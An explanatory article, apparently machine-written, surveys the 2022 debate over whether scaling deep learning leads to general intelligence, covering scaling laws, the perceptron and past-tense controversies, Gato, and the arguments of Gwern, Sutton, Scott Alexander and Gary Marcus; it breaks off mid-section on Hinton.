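# Whether Deep Learning Leads to Artificial General Intelligence: The Debate of 2022

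## Deep learning, scaling and the older dispute over symbols

Deep learning, a way of building computer programs that learn from examples, has been the leading method in artificial intelligence (AI) since 2012. In 2022, after several years of rapid growth in language and image programs, researchers and writers argued in public over whether the method would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability. Some held that larger versions of the existing programs would be enough, or nearly enough. Others wanted to combine deep learning with older techniques based on explicit rules, or to redesign it. Some doubted that the programs understood anything, and some thought "general intelligence" too vague to be a goal. Much of the debate repeated arguments from the 1960s and 1980s over whether a machine that learns from examples can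 do without rules.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. In the simplest design, it switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) gives a small example. Two input units, each either 0 or 1, feed one output unit, which has a threshold of 1.5, over connections of weight 1. If both inputs are on, the total is 2 and the output switches on, but if only one is on, the total is 1 and the output stays off. The network therefore computes the logical function "and", although no line of the program states that rule.

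For anything more useful, the weights come from training. The programmer supplies examples, each pairing an input with the right output. One of the oldest training procedures, developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt around 1960, compares the network's output for each example with the right answer. If the two match, nothing changes. If a unit is off when it should be on, the procedure adds a small fixed amount to the weight of every connection that carried a signal to that unit, and subtracts the same amount from the unit's threshold. If the unit is on when it should be off, the procedure does the reverse. After enough rounds the network gives the right answers, if any set of weights can produce them.

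Modern networks have further layers of units between input and output, and "deep" refers to the number of these layers. During training, an algorithm called back-propagation works backwards from the output to calculate how much each inner connection contributed to an error. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In *Deep Learning* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of handwritten digits, where the inputs are images and the correct outputs are labels such as 2 or 3. After training, the network tends to label new images correctly. Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, describes it as essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns.

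### Language models and scaling

A large language model is a large neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of text. Given a stretch of writing, such as "The capital of France is", it outputs a probability for every word or word fragment in a fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the piece that came next in the original text. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6.

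Developers do not have to label the examples, because the correct answers are already in the text, so they can train on enormous collections of books and web pages. To produce text, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the input and repeats. It can answer a question or translate a passage in the same way, since an answer or a translation is a plausible continuation of some text.

The adjustable numbers in a network are called parameters, and their count is the usual measure of the network's size. A well-known network of 1986 had 211,600 connections, according to *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012), a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh. The image-recognition network that revived the field in 2012 had 60 million parameters. GPT-2, a language model that the San Francisco company OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion.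 Its 2020 successor, GPT-3, had much the same design but 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many.

In this debate, scaling meant improving models by increasing their parameters, training data and computing power. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as these quantities grow, a pattern known as a scaling law. Much of the argument in 2022 was about how far a fall in prediction error is evidence of a rise in intelligence.

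### What symbol manipulation is

The older approach to AI starts from rules. Marcus described it briefly in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the science magazine Nautilus. Simple algebra has variables (x and y), operations (such as addition) and bindings, which give a variable its value for one calculation. With the rule x = y + 2, binding y to 12 gives 14, and binding y to 5,000,012 gives 5,000,014, whether or not anyone has ever applied the rule to that number or any number close to it.

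A symbol in this sense is only a code that stands for something, as the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A in most computers. Marcus distinguishes having symbols from processing them algebraically. Neural networks arguably have symbols already, because a language model assigns each word its own list of numbers. The dispute is over algebraic processing, which uses operations that work on any value of a variable, however unfamiliar. Ordinary software depends on such operations. For example, a word processor's "copy" command works on any passage in any document. Grammar seems to have rules of the same kind, and Marcus (2003) writes one as the equation prog = stem + ing, which turns any English verb into its "-ing" form.

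A network that learns addition from examples, by contrast, may give correct sums for numbers like those in its training set and go wrong on numbers far outside it, depending on what the training has fixed in the weights. But explicit rules have done badly at tasks such as recognising faces or speech, where nobody can write the rules down. Both approaches are useful in spell-checking. Programmers once wrote rules about likely slips, such as swapped letters. With enough data, a search engine can instead use the corrections users make themselves, since many people who type "teh book" then type "the book". In his Nautilus essay, Marcus reports that real spell-checkers tend to combine the two methods, and he uses this example to argue for hybrid systems in general.

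In the early decades of AI, symbolic approaches had most of the prestige. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, proposed in 1976 that symbol manipulation was necessary for general intelligence and that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show it. The scaling hypothesis of the 2020s was a comparably sweeping claim about neural networks.

### The perceptron controversy

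In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, presented the perceptron, an early neural network, to the press in Washington. The machine had not been built yet, so an IBM computer simulated it. The New York Times reported that the simulation had correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right of a field in 97 of 100 cases. The newspaper also reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

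The demonstration was narrower than it sounded. Olazaran explains that the perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, not by their shape. It could not have told squares from triangles if they had been about the same size and scattered over both sides of the grid.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of symbolic AI who had been at school with Rosenblatt, worked with the mathematician Seymour Papert to establish what such machines could not do. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved limits on networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. The simplest example of a function these networks cannot compute is "exclusive or", which should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must stay off, so the threshold cannot be below 0. Each input alone must switch the output on, so each weight must exceed the threshold.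 But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the output wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids this. The problem can be solved by adding a unit between input and output that switches on only when both inputs are on and cancels their effect.

For pictures, Minsky and Papert required each unit in the fixed first stage to take input from only a small part of the image, because the design's appeal lay in combining many local observations. They then showed that deciding whether the number of dark points is odd or even takes at least one unit with input from the whole image. On a 100-by-100 grid, deciding whether a figure is in one piece takes units that each have input from many hundreds of points. An ordinary computer program can do both easily.

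Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people are no better, since nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or an even number of dots. Block also objected that the single-layer perceptron had only been a first step. Minsky and Papert had no proof about networks with more layers, only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be "sterile".

Many people nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of those involved, attributes this largely to the strong position symbolic AI had gained by then. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, provided about three quarters of American AI funding in the decade from 1964 and concentrated it on a few centres of symbolic research. Rosenblatt never obtained the money for a large machine, and he died in a boating accident in 1971. Two leading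 neural network groups had already moved to other work by the mid-1960s, before the book appeared, so the popular story that it ended neural network research gets the order of events wrong. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) calls that story an official history, which helped to legitimise symbolic AI and which researchers rewrote after neural networks revived.

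That account probably gives too little weight to the technical problem. Olazaran's own evidence shows that researchers in the 1960s knew they needed more layers and had no adequate way to train them. Minsky and Papert were right about the machines they analysed but guessed wrong about the ones that followed.

### The past-tense debate

Back-propagation supplied the missing training method, and in the mid-1980s neural networks returned under the name of connectionism. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert recalled a planning meeting in late 1985 at which he, at least, would not have believed that connectionism would soon dominate discussion of AI.

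The best-known dispute of the revival was about English verbs. Children first use a few past tenses correctly, including irregular ones such as "came" and "went". Later they start to say "comed" or "wented", and if an adult teaches them the invented verb "rick", they say "ricked". Eventually they use both regular and irregular forms correctly. Linguists took the middle stage as strong evidence that the child has learned a rule.

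Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), built a network that went through similar stages without containing any explicit rule. Its inputs coded the sounds of a verb's root and its outputs those of the past tense, and they trained it with Rosenblatt's procedure. They explained the effect with a toy version that had eight input and eight output units. It first learned two patterns, one that followed a general regularity and one that broke it, and soon had each output unit right about 90 percent of the time. Training then switched to 18 patterns, 17 of them regular. After ten rounds the network was wrongly regularising the exception. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it got nearly everything right.

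They also tested the full network on 86 verbs absent from its training. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, its answers included the correct past tense. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", alongside the regularised "weeped" and "clinged". Some of its errors were unlike any a person would make, such as "membled", which it produced along with "mailed" for "mail".

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), praised the model's precision and then listed eight objections to it, including that it could not represent certain words, could learn rules that occur in no human language, and gave the wrong explanation of why children start to say things like "bringed". The toy network's relapse followed a sudden change in the mix of examples, so its learning was much less like a child's than the matching stages suggest. The error "membled" points to a more basic difficulty.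 A rule that adds "-ed" to any verb stem leaves the rest of the word alone, but the network had to reconstruct every sound of the word from its weights.

Pinker and Prince also distinguished three claims that are often confused. Networks might be the hardware on which the mind's rules run, in which case theories of rules would survive mostly intact. They might replace rules altogether, and rules would then be only a rough summary of what the network does. Or they might lead to new and unfamiliar kinds of symbol. Pinker and Prince read Rumelhart and McClelland's work as supporting the second claim, which they rejected.

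The dispute went on for decades. McClelland and Patterson later defended the network account, arguing that a true rule should appear suddenly and apply regardless of a verb's sound and meaning, while children's learning is gradual and sensitive to both. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had "won", though they saw the network's core ideas being used in many areas of language research.

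### Deep learning's return and the systems of 2022

Interest in neural networks faded again in the early 2000s. It returned in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton achieved the best results yet on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Their network learned from roughly a million labelled images in about a thousand categories. Training networks with several layers was already an old idea, and Marcus credits the success partly to faster computers and larger datasets, which had made the method practical for the first time.

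Some of the people were the same too. Hinton had helped to put together the 1986 volumes in which the past-tense network appeared, and in 2015 compared symbols to the aether, the substance that physicists once wrongly believed to carry light. Marcus had worked with Pinker on children's past-tense errors. In March 2022 Marcus's Nautilus essay suggested that scaling might already be close to diminishing returns. Six events of the following nine months brought the argument to a much wider public:

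- 4 April: Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters.
- 6 April: OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions.
- 12 May: DeepMind, Google's sister company, presented Gato, one network for hundreds of different tasks.
- 23 May: Google presented Imagen, a rival to DALL-E 2.
- 11 June: The Washington Post reported a Google engineer's belief that LaMDA, the company's conversational model, was sentient.
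- 30 November: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat program that anyone could try free of charge.

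## The case that larger models would be enough

The most confident optimists of 2022 could cite measured progress in language models. The models had improved for several years at a rate their developers could estimate in advance, and nobody had found a size at which the improvement stopped.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. Nearly all were transformers, the network design behind the GPT models. When neither data nor computing power held a model back, its error depended on its number of parameters, N, through a power law:

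L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L is the average prediction error per token (a word or word fragment). N_c is a constant of about 88 trillion that depends on details such as the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The exponent matters more because it determines how fast the error falls as parameters are added. Using ten times as many parameters multiplies the error by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of 16 percent. Doubling the parameters cuts the error by 5 percent, and halving the error takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

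The formula gives an error of about 2.3 for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 10 percent. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the error falls to 1.6, equivalent to a probability of 20 percent.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computing power. They could change the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the error, which suggested that size mattered more than clever design. They saw no sign of the trend flattening at the upper end, but noted that it must do so before the error reaches zero.

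The study also recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher were both trained on about 300 billion tokens, and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia was trained on 270 billion.

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. One of their three methods fitted the error to this formula, where D is the number of training tokens:

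L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The middle term shrinks as the network grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grows. If a developer enlarges only the network, the last term stays the same and limits the gain.

Part of the disagreement came from how training was scheduled. Developers usually make the adjustments to a model's weights smaller during training, and the model does best when this schedule ends as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, so their measurements from the middle of a run made training on less data look worse than it was. Many of their models were also much smaller than those in the later study.

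To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of computation as Gopher, a model four times its size, and clearly outperformed it on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed some of the fitted numbers and found the error margins too narrow, but its own fit still supported increasing model size and training data together.

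Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that a smaller model is cheaper to run. Chinchilla was good news for the optimists because it showed that developers could get more from the same computing power. But it also made text scarce, since by the same ratio GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly twelve times the number it was trained on.

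### From prediction error to intelligence

A scaling law is a curve fitted to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, calls it a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that researchers usually hold the model's design and training data fixed, and that the fitted values may change when those do. Within these limits, the law predicts a model's average error, but not whether the model will be able to do arithmetic or follow an argument, so the optimists needed a further step in their reasoning.

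In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 soon after GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that a program that predicts human writing well enough must capture logic, causes and how objects behave, because what people write depends on them. Gwern calls this the pretraining thesis. Early in training, a model learns which letters are common, and its error falls from 8 bits per character, which is pure guessing, to about 5. Learning which words exist lowers the error to 3 or 4, and at about 2 the model's sentences start to make sense.

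After that, the remaining errors are rare but hard to remove. A model that chooses "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name has an average error less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always chooses correctly. People given the same prediction task reach about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argued that a model could match them only if it knew that ice cream in a freezer will not melt, and kept track of which characters in a story were dead.

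He also gave a reason why a network might learn a method instead of memorising answers. A few memorised sums take up less room than a general procedure for addition, but the table of sums grows with the number of examples while the procedure stays the same size. Eventually, learning the procedure becomes the easier way to reduce error. The strong scaling hypothesis is the more general claim that once researchers have a network design they can enlarge and apply to many kinds of data, increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all of it.

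Before GPT-3, Gwern did not find the pretraining thesis fully convincing. He accepted that a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but thought training might never come close to producing one. Training might require more text than exists, or the network might go on absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which nobody had specifically designed it to do.

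Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's error, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in natural logarithms. In the same unit, the error fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.7. This fairly modest fall came with a large change in abilities. Gwern knew of no one who had made a numerical prediction of where the new ability would appear, or who could tell what the next fall in error would bring.

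Sceptics could accept that error would keep falling without concluding that larger models would be enough. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* set out the enthusiasts' argument, which began with that premise, and predicted that later models would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning but that this would lead to little. That forecast has failed. By September 2025 a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although such models had received further training beyond text prediction.

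Gwern has since raised a more awkward problem for his own thesis. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay he finished in 2026, he notes that even GPT-2 seems to be better than people at predicting the next token. If matching people at prediction were enough for understanding, GPT-2 should have understood as much as they do. He suggests that people may be better at predicting the tokens that matter most, an advantage that an average over all tokens would hide.

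Gwern's general view has hardly weakened. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, he reported that the scaling curves had not bent. His 2026 essay describes deep learning as increasingly likely to be the final paradigm in AI, but it also proposes a major change in how to scale. Developers would train an enormous network on a small, carefully filtered dataset, making unusually large adjustments to its weights, in the hope of forcing it to find general rules. Gwern considers the idea unlikely to be right. Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, points out that such a project might cost billions of dollars and look like a failure until it worked.

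Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 image-recognition network and later co-founded OpenAI, was an early believer in scaling. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he now describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research to follow.

### The bitter lesson

Another argument came from the history of AI. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power had worked best in the long run. Building in human knowledge usually helps during the few years a research project lasts, but over a slightly longer period computing becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the others. One of his examples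 is chess, where a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

*The Bitter Lesson* compares kinds of method. Many people took it as support for ever larger language models, but it does not claim that enlarging any existing network would make it generally intelligent. Sutton even doubts that language models are the kind of method the essay favors. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

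Sutton's main objection is that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He argues that it has no goal, so nothing makes one output better than another, and that it does not change when its predictions turn out wrong. Patel replied that a model trained on text could be a good starting point for learning from experience, and that the Olympiad model seemed to have the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton answered that mathematics is computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

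This reply includes the concession that a language model can acquire goals in at least one field. Sutton's case against starting from human text is also weaker than his case for learning from experience. He agreed that researchers could start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said that in practice they had always become locked into the human knowledge. He admitted that he was speculating about why.

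The limited supply of text strengthens his doubts. In the 2026 talk *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers argued that Sutton's comparison with games fits language badly. A program can generate endless games of Go, but facts about the world and new patterns of language have to keep coming from people. Text written by models can provide more examples of what a summary looks like, but it can't supply the facts in it. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call such synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

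Sutton has acted on this view. Although he wrote the optimists' favourite essay, he is now working on an alternative to the system they favour. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of one of his talks, calls for agents that learn continually and plan with world models. He set out how such agents might work in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to The Tech (2026), which noted that he had called large-scale training on text a "dead end" for superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that by July 2026 Sutton had left the company Keen to found Oak Lab, where he hopes to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

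### Gato

Up to 2022 most of the evidence for scaling came from text. DeepMind's Gato applied the same recipe to action. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, turned every kind of input and output into tokens so that one network could learn from all of them:

- Words and word fragments became whole numbers from 0 to 31,999.
- Button presses in video games became numbers from 0 to 1,023.
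- Continuous quantities, such as the turning force at a robot's joint, went into 1,024 bins, with numbers from 32,000 to 33,023.
- Images became sequences of small squares, each 16 pixels by 16.

A game or a robot's movements then became one long sequence of observations and actions. Gato, a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters, learned to predict the text and actions in such sequences. The researchers prompted it with part of a successful demonstration, followed by the current observation. It produced an action one token at a time, the game or robot carried it out, and the next observation joined the sequence.

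Gato trained on 604 tasks. Most of the data came from specialist programs that had each learned one task by reinforcement learning, so Gato was largely imitating experts. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100, it scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. The same design did so in 44 when it trained on Atari games alone, so at this size, training on other tasks as well lowered its Atari performance. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot without delay. They compared networks of three sizes, found that the larger ones did better, and suggested that further scaling would help.

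Doing many tasks is different from using what was learned on one task to learn another. To test the second ability, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data and then gave a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each. For balancing a pole on a simulated cart, pretraining on all the training data worked best, but pretraining on text and images alone gave no benefit. For a simulated assembly task, pretraining on text and images alone made the results worse. For the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining did better than any of the pretrained ones.

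The most encouraging result came from a real robot arm. Gato had been trained on examples of the arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, along with some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for a network that started from scratch. But the old and new tasks were very similar. Gwern now writes that training on robot data has shown "zero transfer" to other tasks, which is too strong for Gato, since data from other control tasks did help with the pole task. Still, there was little sign that training on text made Gato better at control tasks.

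A larger Gato might have settled the matter. According to Gwern, that line of research ended after ChatGPT appeared, when Google merged its AI groups and turned to building a competing language model.

### Nando de Freitas's thread

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, drew a much bolder conclusion on 14 May 2022, when he replied on Twitter to a sceptical opinion article: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The press took up the slogan, but in the same message he also listed what remained to be done. Models had to become bigger, safer, faster at producing output and more efficient in their use of computing power. They also needed smarter memory, more kinds of input, innovative data, and ways of learning both from recordings and during use. He wrote that solving these problems would deliver AGI.

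Several items on the list correspond to limits that Reed and colleagues had reported. Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few to learn a new task from a demonstration in its input, so the researchers had to retrain it for each new task. It had learned only from recordings. It also had to stay small because a larger network would have responded too slowly to control the robot. De Freitas mentioned S4, a network design for handling longer sequences, as an example of the research needed. S4 is a change of design as well as a way to make models bigger.

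The thread's claim is therefore weaker than its slogan. If better memory and new ways of learning count as scaling, the word covers much of AI research, and it is hard to imagine a result that would refute the claim. De Freitas did rule out philosophy about symbols, writing that the field did not need it because large networks have no trouble creating and manipulating symbols. He also endorsed Sutton's lesson, though he called it sweet rather than bitter.

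### Scott Alexander's argument

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued for a more cautious conclusion. He had already retested GPT-3 on questions that earlier models had failed, and he now asked whether such failures could show that scaling was a dead end, as Marcus believed.

He first compared GPT-2, which had about a billion parameters and reasoned badly, with GPT-3, which had about 100 billion and reasoned noticeably better. He put the human brain's equivalent at 100 trillion, an answer he called "irresponsible" because nobody knows how to make the comparison. On these figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller. He thought it made little sense to conclude from this progress that a brain-sized model would fail. He asked why, if one model could solve 20 percent of all reasoning problems and the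 next 40 percent, a later one should not solve them all.

This is a good reply to someone who treats GPT-3's mistakes as proof, but it is a poor forecast, because the percentages are invented and two points do not show where a curve will level off. At Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, a brain-sized model with 100 trillion parameters would also need 2,000 trillion tokens of text and about two million times Chinchilla's computing power. Gwern later wrote that many neuroscience results suggest each of the brain's 100 trillion "parameters" is worth thousands in an artificial network. This is puzzling, because GPT-3 would then be far smaller than a thousandth of a brain, yet it seems to know more than that size would imply.

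Marcus thought that GPT-3's absurd errors showed it had no world model. Alexander replied that people have one only approximately. A five-year-old he tested did only slightly better than GPT-3 on Marcus's questions, and adults reason badly in dreams or when they are not concentrating. He also cited the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that a place called Novaya Zemlya always has snow. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, one man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

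Alexander concluded that the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds up more abstract ones until some of them work like logic. In his view, a world model is one of the deepest layers of this pattern matching. It needs more capacity than the shallower layers but not a different mechanism.

The examples support only part of this. One child is a very small sample. The peasant said he would believe an old man who had been there and seen a white bear, so he may have been applying a strict rule about evidence rather than failing to draw an inference. People's lapses show that someone with a world model can still occasionally talk nonsense, but they don't show that GPT-3 had a world model or that more text would produce one.

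Alexander cited the brain as evidence that one mechanism could be enough. When one part dies, another can often take over its work. Most people have an area for reading in about the same place, although writing is too recent for evolution to have created one. He inferred that the brain starts as a fairly uniform mass of neurons, which specialise according to the signals they receive. Reed and colleagues cited similar ideas in support of using one network for everything. But a brain region that can learn many different things may still have inherited much of its way of learning, and Alexander accepted that people are not blank slates.

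His evolutionary argument is that the roughly five million years separating humans from chimpanzees were long enough for brains to grow but probably too short for a fundamentally new design to evolve, so much of the difference in ability may come from size. Even if this is right, it is evidence only about enlarging a primate brain, which hundreds of millions of years of evolution had already shaped for seeing, moving and learning from very little data. It doesn't show whether a transformer trained on text is similar enough to benefit from greater size in the same way, which is the point in dispute.

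Alexander put his confidence in this theory at "close to 50-50", and objected mainly to Marcus's certainty that scaling would fail. He closed with five forecasts about language models and AGI, each with a probability.

Alexander also had a fallback argument that did not depend on brains. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer to write poetry. Deep Blue, the computer that beat one, could not even play checkers. Programs had repeatedly done things that people thought required general intelligence, so Alexander expected language models to become powerful, and perhaps dangerous, even if they never thought as people do.

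## The case for combining neural networks with symbols

Gary Marcus, the sceptic whom Alexander was answering, wanted researchers to keep deep learning but combine it with symbols. Despite its title, his Nautilus essay of 10 March 2022, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", concluded that neither would be enough alone. He compared AI to a world in which some metalworkers believed in iron and others in carbon, and nobody thought of combining them to make steel. The hybrid (or neurosymbolic) systems he wanted join a network's ability to learn from data to the explicit rules of ordinary software.

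Marcus had two objections to relying on the scaling laws. First, he called them "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law, a trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed. Second, he did not accept that success at predicting words measures comprehension. This objection is stronger because it would apply even if the scaling laws held indefinitely.

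Gary Marcus had worked out much of this position with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and his co-author on the book *Rebooting AI*. In 2020 they gave GPT-3 short stories to finish. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died.

Marcus argued that GPT-3 had learned which words go together but not how the world works. In *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, an interview with Kaspersen (2021), he said that people combine what their senses tell them with what they know to be plausible. Someone who sees ripples in a stream that look like a car dismisses the impression, because cars don't float. He also said that a programmer can retrieve every record with a certain ZIP code from a database, but could not make GPT-3 discard every answer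 that encouraged suicide, because it had no explicit representation of what its answers meant.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Marcus's central argument is that neural networks generalise well to new cases close to their training examples (interpolation) but poorly to cases far from any example (extrapolation). A rule over a variable, such as x = y + 2, does not have this weakness because applying it does not depend on the examples.

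He described an early test of this to Leah Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*. In 1998 he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks could then copy some even numbers they had not seen before, but they consistently failed on odd ones.

The way networks learn explains the failure. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the input unit for the last digit never carried a signal during training, and the usual training procedures do not change the weight of a connection that carries no signal. The correct last digit was always 0, so the output unit for that digit learned to stay off. Given 1111 (the number 15), the network will tend to output 1110 (the number 14). A person who had seen 2 copied as 2 and 8 copied as 8 would presumably copy 15 correctly.

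Marcus concluded that approximating a function is different from learning it. He borrowed the distinction between extension and intension from philosophy. The extension of "even number" is the list of all even numbers, and its intension is the abstract meaning. In his view, neural networks work only with extensions.

Children seem to be better than neural networks at recognizing a pattern in new examples. In a 1999 experiment, Marcus played infants two minutes of nonsense sentences such as "ga na na", and then sentences made of new syllables. The infants could tell when the new sentences followed a different pattern. The neural networks of the time could not learn to do this.

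The copying test shows that one kind of network fails, but the training examples fit both "copy the number" and "copy every digit except the last, and make that one 0" equally well. People tend to choose the first rule, but Marcus's networks did not learn it. A designer could lead a network to the first rule by making it use one set of weights for all the digits, much as image-recognition networks use the same weights for every part of a picture. What the network learned about the other digits would then apply to the last one. Marcus could answer that sharing weights this way is itself building in an operation over a variable. Even so, the failure comes from a particular design and is not a limit on all neural networks.

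The argument is also harder to test on a large language model. Marcus told Kaspersen that networks do poorly when a new case is far enough from the old ones "in some sense". In the copying test, it is clear which digit the training left out, but when a model has trained on trillions of words, nobody can say in advance which questions are far from that text. A determined critic can therefore describe any success as interpolation.

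Some tests are designed to avoid this problem by using tasks that are unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the test's unpublished games, according to ARC Prize's September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model had probably encountered similar games, but it is unlikely to have memorised these. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that neural networks fail whenever they face something new.

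### Four reasons for hybrids

Marcus gave four reasons for expecting hybrids to do better than deep learning alone.

Marcus's first argument was about knowledge. Much of what people know, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form, and he thought it foolhardy to build a general intelligence that had to relearn it all from scratch. This objection applies better to a robot that learns by trial and error than to a language model, which learns from text that people have written. Sutton has the opposite complaint, that language models depend too much on human knowledge. Marcus thought they lacked knowledge in the form of explicit statements, which a program can look up and combine reliably.

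His second reason was that networks struggled even with arithmetic. He cited research showing that a model's success at such problems depends on how often the numbers appeared in its training text, as his account of interpolation would predict. But this weakness did not keep language models from doing harder mathematics, as the 2025 Olympiad result showed.

The third reason was precision. Marcus argued that symbols are better for reasoning through complicated situations, representing how parts make up a whole, and searching large databases. They also suit formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design does what its specification requires. Chip makers use it widely for microprocessors. Testing a neural network gives weaker assurance because it covers only the inputs tried.

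Lastly, networks are opaque. Developers can see what goes in and what comes out, but they have trouble telling why a network made a particular decision. When the decision is wrong, they often have no better fix than more data.

Most of this supports the conclusion that a general intelligence must be able to use symbols, but that doesn't mean people have to build them in. Marcus's opponents disputed different parts of the argument.

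### Hinton's aether and de Freitas's learned symbols

Geoffrey Hinton had once worked towards the kind of combination Marcus wanted. In 1990 he published a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on how networks might process symbols. It included a network by David Touretzky that could build and change composite symbol structures. Marcus thought this was the right approach and wrote in Nautilus that he had never fully understood why Hinton gave it up.

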